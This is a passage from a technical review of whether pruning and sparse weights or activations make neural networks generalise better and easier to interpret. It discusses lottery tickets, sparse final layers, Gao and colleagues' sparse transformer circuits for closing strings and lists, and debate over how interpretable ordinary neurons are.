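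The exact pattern of connections may matter less than how many each layer keeps. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), winning tickets did best overall, but for ResNet-18 and VGG11, shuffling the connections within each layer gave comparable accuracy. None of these results explains why a pruned network would beat a dense one, since most tickets match it at best.

Xu and colleagues compared pruned and newly trained Llama models to test whether Liu and colleagues' findings hold for language models. They found a broadly similar split between removing whole units and removing single weights. They suggest that the sparse networks trained from random weights were at a disadvantage because their pattern of connections was fixed. They trained each model on the data in only one random order, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

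### Tests on language models and without retraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, which leaves them little opportunity to overfit. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, pruned models with 58 to 468 million weights while training them on web text. The loss jumped at each pruning step, but the jumps barely affected the final loss. The disruption therefore did not noticeably help, unlike in Bartoldson and colleagues' image classifiers.

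The final loss depended on the average number of weights over training. Suppose a model has 100 million weights for the first quarter of its training steps, shrinks steadily to 20 million over the next half, and stays at that size for the last quarter. Its average is 25 + 30 + 5 = 60 million, so it should reach about the same loss as a dense model with 60 million weights trained on the same text. A model's final size therefore does not determine its loss. But a smaller average size raised the loss, so these models gained nothing from having less capacity.

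Language models do memorise some passages, however. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to choose which ones. Afterwards the models could reproduce fewer training passages word for word, and their perplexity on WikiText stayed the same or improved. Removing random heads sometimes reduced memorisation further. In one test it left 330 memorised passages in GPT-2-XL instead of 473, but perplexity rose from 10.08 to 146.82, so less memorisation doesn't guarantee better predictions. The improvement on WikiText may also be partly because WikiText was used to choose the heads.

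Pruning sometimes helps even without further training, and neither noise during training nor longer training can explain this. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports that removing the smallest weights from small networks that tell two digits apart sometimes improved their scores on held-out images. The paper suggests that these weights had caused minor overfitting. Removing half of OPT-175B's weights with SparseGPT also slightly improved perplexity, though SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights.

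### Whether the number of weights is the right measure

A defender of the size explanation can reply that the number of weights is the wrong measure of size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes nominal capacity, which covers everything a network could represent, from effective capacity, which covers only what training can reach. A network with many weights could have a low effective capacity. But the same networks and training methods that generalise well can also fit completely random labels, so training can still reach a very large range of solutions.

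Description length avoids this problem because it measures the particular solution that training found. The same network may need a much longer description after memorising random labels than after training on real ones. The Occam bound shows that a short description limits overfitting even if the network has many weights.

Description length could also explain why noise helps. In a flat solution, the weights do not have to be precise. If every weight can move twice as far without raising the loss, each needs one fewer bit, which shortens the description of a network with 10 million weights by 10 million bits. Temporarily setting filters to zero, or training for longer, might therefore shorten a network's description without removing any weights. The experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues are evidence against the number of weights as an explanation, but not against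 description length, which neither group measured.

The reply is only useful if researchers measure description length independently of generalisation. Otherwise they could explain any improvement by saying the network must have become simpler. The simplification must also come before the improvement. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network trained with an L1 penalty to carry out an algorithm. It generalised almost as soon as its training loss settled, and its circuit shrank only later, so the smaller circuit cannot have caused the generalisation.

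Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of one network for a normal time, for longer, or with filters temporarily set to zero. They would permanently prune some copies from each group, then compress all the finished networks with the same method, chosen in advance, and count the bits needed to keep each network's training loss nearly unchanged. If description length explains the benefit, networks with equal training loss and equally long descriptions should do equally well on new data, however they were trained. If the training method still predicts their accuracy, it must help in some other way. Repeating the experiment with wrong labels would show whether the answer depends on the quality of the data. The result would depend on the compression method, since a poor one could miss a short description.

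## The case that weight-sparse models can be understood

A network described by only 500 weights can still be hard to understand, because a reader has to work out what each intermediate value stands for. Supporters of weight-sparse models argue that limiting connections during training makes this easier, because it favours intermediate values with meanings that people can recognise.

### A digit classifier with 539 weights

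An experiment from 2020 tested whether pruning alone makes a small network readable. The network classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with 26,432 weights in total. Pruning with the lottery-ticket procedure left 539 weights, and accuracy on new images fell from just over 95% to 90.5%. A graph of the remaining computation, with a point for each operation, still had 963 points and 1,173 lines, which was too many to follow.

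Most of the lines ran from the pixels to the first hidden layer. These weights can be read without a graph, because each neuron's weights form an image showing which pixels raise or lower its activation. The experimenters therefore left the first layer dense and pruned only the later ones. The new network kept 95% of its weights and scored 93.5%, but it was much easier to read, because images summarised the first-layer neurons and the later layers had several times fewer connections than before. A reader could see, for instance, that ink in the middle of the image counted against a zero. The score for the digit 2 never changed, so the network chose 2 when the scores for all the other digits were low.

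Pruning helped much less with a convolutional network. Because it reuses each filter across the whole image, even a filter with a single weight adds many lines to the graph. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to read. Which connections are missing matters more, as does whether the remaining ones can be summarised another way.

### Sparse final layers

In many classifiers, the final layer is the natural place to remove connections. It adds up the features that the rest of the network has computed and produces a score for each class. In ResNet-50 it combines 2,048 features for each of 1,000 kinds of object, which takes about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of trained networks as they were and fitted a new final layer with a penalty that mixes L1 and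 L2:

λ(α · L1 + ½(1 − α) · L2)

The researchers weakened the penalty step by step to produce a series of layers from empty to dense, then used the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach that accuracy.

They then measured how much of each layer's accuracy came from its largest weights. The table gives results for ImageNet, using the ten strongest features, and for deciding whether a film review is positive, using the five strongest.

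| Task | Final layer | All features | Strongest features only | All except the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The five strongest features of the dense review classifier explain almost nothing about its decisions. Alone, they do little better than guessing, and the classifier works almost as well without them. In the sparse version, five features account for all of the layer's accuracy.

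Wong and colleagues also tested whether people understand the sparse layers better. They showed paid volunteers pictures of five features that a layer uses to recognise an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. The volunteers then chose which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, while guessing would give 33.3%. Part of this gap is built into the test, because five features are a large share of what a sparse layer uses and a tiny share of what a dense layer uses. But anyone studying a dense layer also sees only a small share of it, since nobody can look at 2,048 features for every class.

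The sparse layers also exposed a fault in a model for detecting abusive comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating the names of religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated them as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to abusive comments changed the model's classification to harmless in 74.4% of cases. It did the same in 62.2% of cases when the model used its original dense layer, where the fault was hard to see.

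These findings concern only the last step of a network's computation. Inspecting a sparse final layer may show that the model recognises quills by a feature that responds to feathers, but not how the earlier layers compute that feature.

### Few connections and narrow features

Work on sparse final layers also bears on whether limiting connections produces general features. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, limited each class to an average of at most five features, then retrained the rest of the network to suit the sparse layer. When the layer could use any of the 2,048 features, it used several hundred, and many were used for only one class. On a set of 200 bird species, this sparse network reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the dense network. With only 50 features in total, the species had to share them, and accuracy fell to 84.0%.

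Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) explain in *QPM* that a class limited to five connections can meet the limit by using features that already detect the class. In PIP-Net, an earlier method that limits connections but not the number of features, some features had 99% of their activation on a single class. Such features reveal little more about why a model classified an image as a Doberman than that its Doberman detector was active.

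QPM assigns each class five of 50 features, all with the same weight, and no two classes have the same five. On average, 97.0% of a feature's activation falls outside its main bird species, compared with 75.6% for PIP-Net. QPM's accuracy on the birds is 85.1%. In a version trained on ImageNet, the classes for Rottweilers and Dobermans differ only in a feature for the head. We can therefore predict that the model will have trouble when the head is out of view, and it did mistake a Doberman for a Rottweiler in such a photograph. *CHiQPM* (2025) adds explanations at several levels of detail, which let the model answer with a group of related classes.

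In these image classifiers, limiting the number of connections meant that each class used few features, but classes shared features only when the total number of features was limited. A shared feature may still not have one general meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both red wings and long beaks would also be useful for identifying many species. Norrenbrock and Kaiser's group expect that some of their 50 features are polysemantic and consider this hard to measure.

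### Why sparse weights might keep concepts apart

Gao and colleagues extend the limit on connections to the whole network. A transformer's residual stream is a running list of numbers, and each position in it is a *channel*. In a dense model, every neuron reads every channel, so a concept such as "inside a string" can be spread over hundreds of channels without adding connections. In a sparse model, each extra channel requires extra connections. If 20 neurons use the "inside a string" concept, they need 20 connections in total to read it from one channel, but 160 if it is spread over eight. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that a tight limit makes the model less likely to spread a concept over several channels or to use more neurons than the concept requires.

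A model under this limit can still be large. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. This combination should reduce superposition if the hypothesis is right.

### The training method

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. After every step of the AdamW optimiser, top-k selection keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, including those that turn tokens into numbers. Annealing gradually tightens this limit over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The mild limit on activations also uses top-k selection.

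Several further choices make the models easier to train or to read:

- The learning rate rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. Without this change, gradual tightening brought no benefit.
- Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop working altogether.
- A dense table adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorise which tokens often follow one another.
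- Attention heads are small, which seemed to make each more likely to have a single role.

Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, adapted for language models. The loss was slightly higher at every sparsity level, which agrees with what Gale and colleagues found on larger tasks.

Larger OpenAI models generated the Python code used for training. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. The researchers included the simple code to make circuits easier to find in small models, but they did not test how much it helped. The circuits might therefore be less tidy in models trained on more varied text.

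### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two. In a third, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable holds a string or a set, which Python programs extend differently.

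For each task, the researchers look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. They divide the model into nodes: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The search works like training, but it adjusts a mask over the nodes and leaves the model's weights alone:

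1. Give every node a number between −1 and 1.
2. Keep the node if its number is positive. Otherwise, replace its activation with its average over the training text.
3. Measure the loss on the task and add a penalty for each node kept.
4. Adjust the numbers to lower the total, and repeat.

The choice in step 2 jumps from "remove" to "keep" at zero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Louizos and colleagues solved a similar problem with random gates. Gao and colleagues keep the jump when they run the model, but replace its slope with that of a smooth curve when they calculate gradients.

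After the search, they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which typically corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then count the edges between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token, so one circuit must work for the whole task. Some methods for dense models instead produce a separate circuit for each prompt.

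By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. The ratio was similar when the researchers required more or less accuracy from the circuits. In the reverse test, they removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are thus both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least when averages replace the missing parts.

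Some of the 16-fold difference comes from how the circuits are measured. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense model every node that could connect to another does. Ten neurons that take input from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but may have only a few in a sparse one. The larger count is still meaningful, because anyone trying to understand the dense circuit would have to find out which of the 100 edges matter. But it does not show that the dense model uses 16 times as many concepts for the task.

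### How a model closes a string

The clearest example is the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues could draw all of it in one diagram.

It relies on an attention head, in which the current token has a number called a *query*, and each token up to that point has a *key* and a *value*, which are also numbers. The head multiplies the query by each key and converts the products into shares of attention that add up to 1, with larger products getting much larger shares. It then averages the values, weighted by those shares, to produce its output.

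When the code contains a string that opens with a quotation mark, the circuit works as follows:

1. The token with the opening mark writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double marks.
2. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active for either kind of mark. A second becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. They write their results to two channels, a "quote detector" and a "quote type classifier".
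3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query is positive whatever the current token is, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative one raises that of a single mark.

Suppose the query is 1 and there are ten tokens so far, with a key of 5 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for the rest. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and all other values are 0, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

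The researchers checked parts of this account on the whole training text, not just the task prompts. The channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside strings in double quotes, negative inside strings in single quotes and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel because it was so clear, and not every node in the circuit has a single meaning on all text. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss slightly, by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation.

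The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could trace a circuit with so few connections from the weights alone, without first choosing a task. This would be hopeless in a dense model because each neuron has thousands of connections.

### Counting brackets, and a predicted failure

The circuit for closing lists is more complex but allows a stronger test. In Python, a list nested inside another ends with two closing brackets, while a flat list ends with one. The model computes which to use in three steps. First, each opening bracket writes to three channels. Next, an attention head with queries close to zero and nearly equal keys attends equally to every token, so its output is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Finally, a second head uses this average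 as its query to produce a yes-or-no answer. A low average leaves nearly all the attention in the head's *attention sink*, which absorbs attention when no token matches the query, while a high average makes the head signal a nested list.

An average is an unreliable way to count. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives 0.05 and two give 0.1, but two among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list looks the same as a short flat one. The researchers therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long lists, and it did. Its mistakes closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. The researchers also predicted the opposite error. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the average rose and the model closed the list with two brackets.

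Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. Dense models may count in the same way, but the evidence for this is indirect because different methods can fail on the same inputs. Gao and colleagues did find that the tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are largely the same for dense models, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained from different starting weights.

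Earlier work on transformers had identified this kind of counting. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a theoretical design for matching brackets in which a head attends equally to all tokens, with a value of +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones. The head's output is the nesting depth divided by the number of tokens. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) describes an ordinary transformer that learned to track movements around a cycle. It scored 61.9%, compared with 20% for guessing, and its counting mechanism produced frequencies instead of counts, which explains why it failed on very long sequences. A specialist might therefore have guessed, without seeing the circuit, that a transformer would miscount brackets in long lists. The circuit also shows which channel carries the count, so a researcher can watch the signal weaken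 as the list grows.

The third circuit identifies a variable's type in two steps. When the code defines a variable called "current" as an empty set, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token for the set. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

| Behaviour | Parts in the explanation | Connections to the rest of the model |
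|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Closing a list | 6 channels | 283 |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The explanation of the list circuit leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels, along with their 1,217 connections. Some of these duplicate the counting in a later layer, so the researchers removed them by hand and strengthened the original signal to compensate. They warn that such adjustments could conceal superposition, although their checks suggested simple duplication here. They doubt that anyone could trace the list circuit without starting from the task, and think the variable circuit may have the same problem.

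Each circuit took a researcher about a day of work. The researchers chose these three of the 20 tasks because their circuits looked simple, so the examples are probably clearer than the average circuit. Still, they show that people can understand some behaviours of a language model down to single weights and use that understanding to make correct predictions.

### Capability and interpretability

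Gao and colleagues compare models on two scales. *Capability* is the loss on the training text, and *interpretability* is the average size of the circuits for the 20 tasks. Lower is better for both. A model is on the *frontier* if no other model beats it on one scale without doing worse on the other.

| Change to the model | Capability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Better |
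| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Better |
| More training text | Better | Usually worse |

Removing weights from a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but reduces its accuracy. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves this tradeoff. For example, a model with a million nonzero weights has an average of 100 per neuron if it has 10,000 neurons, but only 50 if it has 20,000. Each neuron in the wider model is therefore simpler, and training has many more positions in which to place the weights. The wider model can also represent everything the narrower one can, by leaving the extra neurons unused. Golubeva and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy when they widened image classifiers without adding weights.

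Training on more text improved prediction but, less expectedly, generally made the circuits larger. This may be because the model adds refinements for unusual cases, which would make it more accurate but harder to summarise.

Adding some activation sparsity to sparse weights also improved the frontier, but too much made it worse. Activation sparsity arises to some extent without being imposed. As the researchers removed more weights, the values in the residual stream became more concentrated, with most near zero and a few large. This fits the argument that sparse weights discourage a model from spreading each concept over many channels.

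These results support the claim that limiting connections makes circuits easier to read. They do not show that it makes a network learn fewer features, because Gao and colleagues did not count all the features in their models, and the total could have risen or fallen. The best models have few connections but many neurons and channels. A single task uses fewer parts of such a model, but the model has more room for features overall than a narrower one with the same number of weights.

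The features in the circuits are also not especially abstract. The quotation-mark detector responds to a concrete property of a token, and the network makes general use of it by passing its output through an attention head that works at any distance. Nesting depth is more abstract, but the model stores it as an average that fails on long lists. The 32 connections that the string circuit does not use could mean that other behaviours share its features, as the reuse argument predicts, or that the same neurons have unrelated roles.

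Norrenbrock's classifiers with sparse final layers have few features, so classes must share them, which lowers accuracy somewhat and risks combining unrelated meanings in one feature. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers have room for many features, so unrelated meanings can separate, but two tasks need not share a feature. A network can therefore be easy to understand without having found the most general patterns in its data.

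### Limits of the evidence

Even the sparse models contain polysemantic nodes, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while the tools researchers use to separate features in dense models often have millions of units. Alternatively, a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model even when it has neurons to spare, in which case widening the models would not remove it.

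A feature can also be hard to explain because the strength of its activation carries information. For example, a neuron may detect brackets, but an activation of 0.1 may mean something different from one of 0.05. The researchers tested how common this is by restricting every node in a circuit to two values, low and high, and measuring how much worse the circuit performed. Many circuits still worked, and wider models generally did better, though the results varied a lot. But at a fixed width, models with more nonzero weights did better than sparser ones. Fewer connections made circuits smaller but also made their features less like simple switches. Perhaps a model with few connections has to send more information through each of them.

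Some features that fail a test for on-off behaviour are still clear. One node in the bracket circuit is easy to understand even though it has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text so that the head favours recent tokens. Edge count is also an imperfect measure, because a small circuit can score well even if its nodes have no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size is only a proxy for human understanding and would like a measure closer to their analysis by hand.

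The circuits may also be unfaithful to the model's true computation. Replacing nodes with their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other texts, and the researchers found in early work that their circuits did much worse on the stronger test. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces their main results but disputes that the circuits are faithful.

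All of this evidence comes from small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Training sparse models also takes far more computation than training dense ones. The long-term aim is to fully understand a model about as capable as GPT-3, in the hope that larger models use similar circuits. In reply to Gao and colleagues' announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated help to read them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, even with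 sparse weights.

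## The case that sparse weights are neither sufficient nor necessary

Suppose a neuron in the spam network reads only two inputs, links and attachments, with equal weights. It has few connections, but its activation does not show which of the two is present. Sparse weights therefore do not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, and Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models still contain polysemantic neurons. Pruning likewise did not reduce the number of parts a reader had to understand in Zhang's models. Some critics also argue that limiting connections is unnecessary, either because limiting how many neurons are active at once works better or because ordinary dense models are already readable.

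### Limiting active neurons instead of connections

Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on any token. A neuron that responded to two unrelated things would take up one of those eight places whenever either occurred, and would push the model's predictions in the same direction both times. With so many neurons available, training can give each thing its own neuron.

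The researchers scored 100 neurons from each model on how well a written description predicts their activations. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Activation-sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

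Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.1, and limiting the active neurons raised it by another 0.2. With only 100 neurons per model, the differences between the dense models are uncertain, but the activation-sparse model clearly scored higher.

The limit makes predictions slightly worse. From 35 models of different widths, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that the loss is roughly proportional to

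M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider compensates for this. Widening has limits, however. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons almost never activated.

The model also has small circuits. Given the beginning "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. When the researchers set all but 11 MLP neurons to zero, about 95% of that probability remained, and when they set only those 11 to zero, about a fifth remained. Over 16 such prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to retain 95% of the probability. For some predictions, other neurons could support the same output. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in one story, but removing them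 left 90% of the probability.

These circuits are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each one covers a single prompt instead of a whole task and the count includes only MLP neurons, not attention. The connections are also hard to interpret because every neuron takes input from all 256 channels of the residual stream. A reader therefore learns what a neuron detects mainly from the texts that activate it, and much less from its weights.

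Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. Each dense neuron became a mixture, drawing 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron helped to predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing when a network has too few neurons for its features. But the dense layer also had no limit on the number of active neurons, so the experiment does not show how much of the mixing came from the shortage of neurons.

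### Small circuits in ordinary language models

Neurons in dense language models seemed so hard to interpret that many researchers studied the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This second model rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block. Each neuron in the block applies its nonlinear function separately, and the output weights then mix the results. Using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller.

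Arora and colleagues also improved the method for estimating how much each neuron affects an answer. With the better estimates, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for a singular or plural verb. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

They also studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

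Arora and colleagues accept that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to read easily. A circuit with few neurons can also have a great many connections, which are a bigger obstacle. To reproduce just over 80% of Llama's preference for the right verb, they had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons, while Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings has nine. The gap is not a fair measure of what sparse weights achieve, because Llama is a far larger model and the tasks differ.

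### Coarse and fine neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped present that evidence in *Zoom In*. He now reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog neurons that had seemed to store a car feature. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

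Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. A neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

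The smaller networks thus have fewer and broader features, as people often expect from sparsity. But these networks differ in their number of neurons, not in the share of connections missing. If a network has only one neuron for cars, that neuron is most useful when it responds to what cars have in common. With ten, the network can distinguish sports cars from vans. Removing half the inputs of those ten neurons would still leave ten neurons, so the network would not have to merge them.

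Larger networks also have more weights in total, so this experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. A better test would be to widen a network while keeping its number of weights fixed, and check whether its neurons become more specific. Golubeva and colleagues used this setup to measure accuracy. A broad neuron is also not always an advantage. One that responds to all cars applies to more images, but it discards information the network would need to tell cars apart.

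Korznikov and colleagues' dense layer seems to contradict Cammarata, because it mixed unrelated features when it had too few neurons. The results may differ because the dense layer had to reproduce everything the sparse layer computed and so could not ignore fine distinctions, whereas an image classifier can stop distinguishing between similar cars if doing so barely lowers its accuracy. The features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network were unrelated by design, so that network had no broader concept to use instead. Even in Korznikov and colleagues' dense layer, features that often occurred together shared neurons more than features that rarely occurred together.

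Cammarata proposes that apparently unrelated meanings often arise as a neuron grows. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He calls this *recursive generalization*. The last meaning looks unrelated to the first unless one knows that "diy" came between them.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main role and another 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Much of the difference may come from better tools, and he warns that the new figure depends on what counts as one role. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages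 and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as several roles rather than one.

The superposition hypothesis could be true even if neurons with several meanings are rare, and false even if they are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways in which neurons can have several meanings without superposition. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the activations of two neurons, while feature B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. The sum of the two activations depends only on A, and the difference only on B.

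### How many neurons a model needs for each token

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Unlike Korznikov and colleagues' model, this one was not trained to keep only a few neurons active. Even so, setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts to zero each time the model ran raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

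AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. The description "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron responded to only some of them. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

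inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the removal test to 23 open models. For each one, the test found the smallest number of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models.

| Family | Size in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
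| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5%, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

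The 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai counted are too many for a person to examine to understand one prediction, but that count covers what a model needs to predict ordinary text of every kind. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a choice between two forms of a verb. A model can have readable circuits for particular behaviours and still be too large to understand as a whole. The 286,000 figure also doesn't show whether each neuron has a clear meaning, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

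Whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

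*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tests whether neurons are useful without further training. It reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods trained for that purpose. Knowing what a neuron does can therefore be useful in practice even in a dense model.

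### Effects of the test text

A neuron can look simple because the test text leaves out the cases in which it does something else. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised this objection to Goodfire's work. Interpretability research aims partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on ordinary text may fail where people need them most. The post proposes testing explanations on nonsense, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

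In Tigges and colleagues' own study, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. On text that never mentions tornadoes, it would appear to have a single role. The objection that narrow text can hide a neuron's other roles applies at least as much to models designed to be readable. Korznikov and colleagues trained only on children's stories and found neurons that detect such things as loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. Gao and colleagues used Python code, much of it deliberately simple. A fair comparison between weight-sparse, activation-sparse and dense models would train and test all three on the same varied text.

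Other researchers questioned how much Cammarata's essay changes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

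### Weights that only interfere

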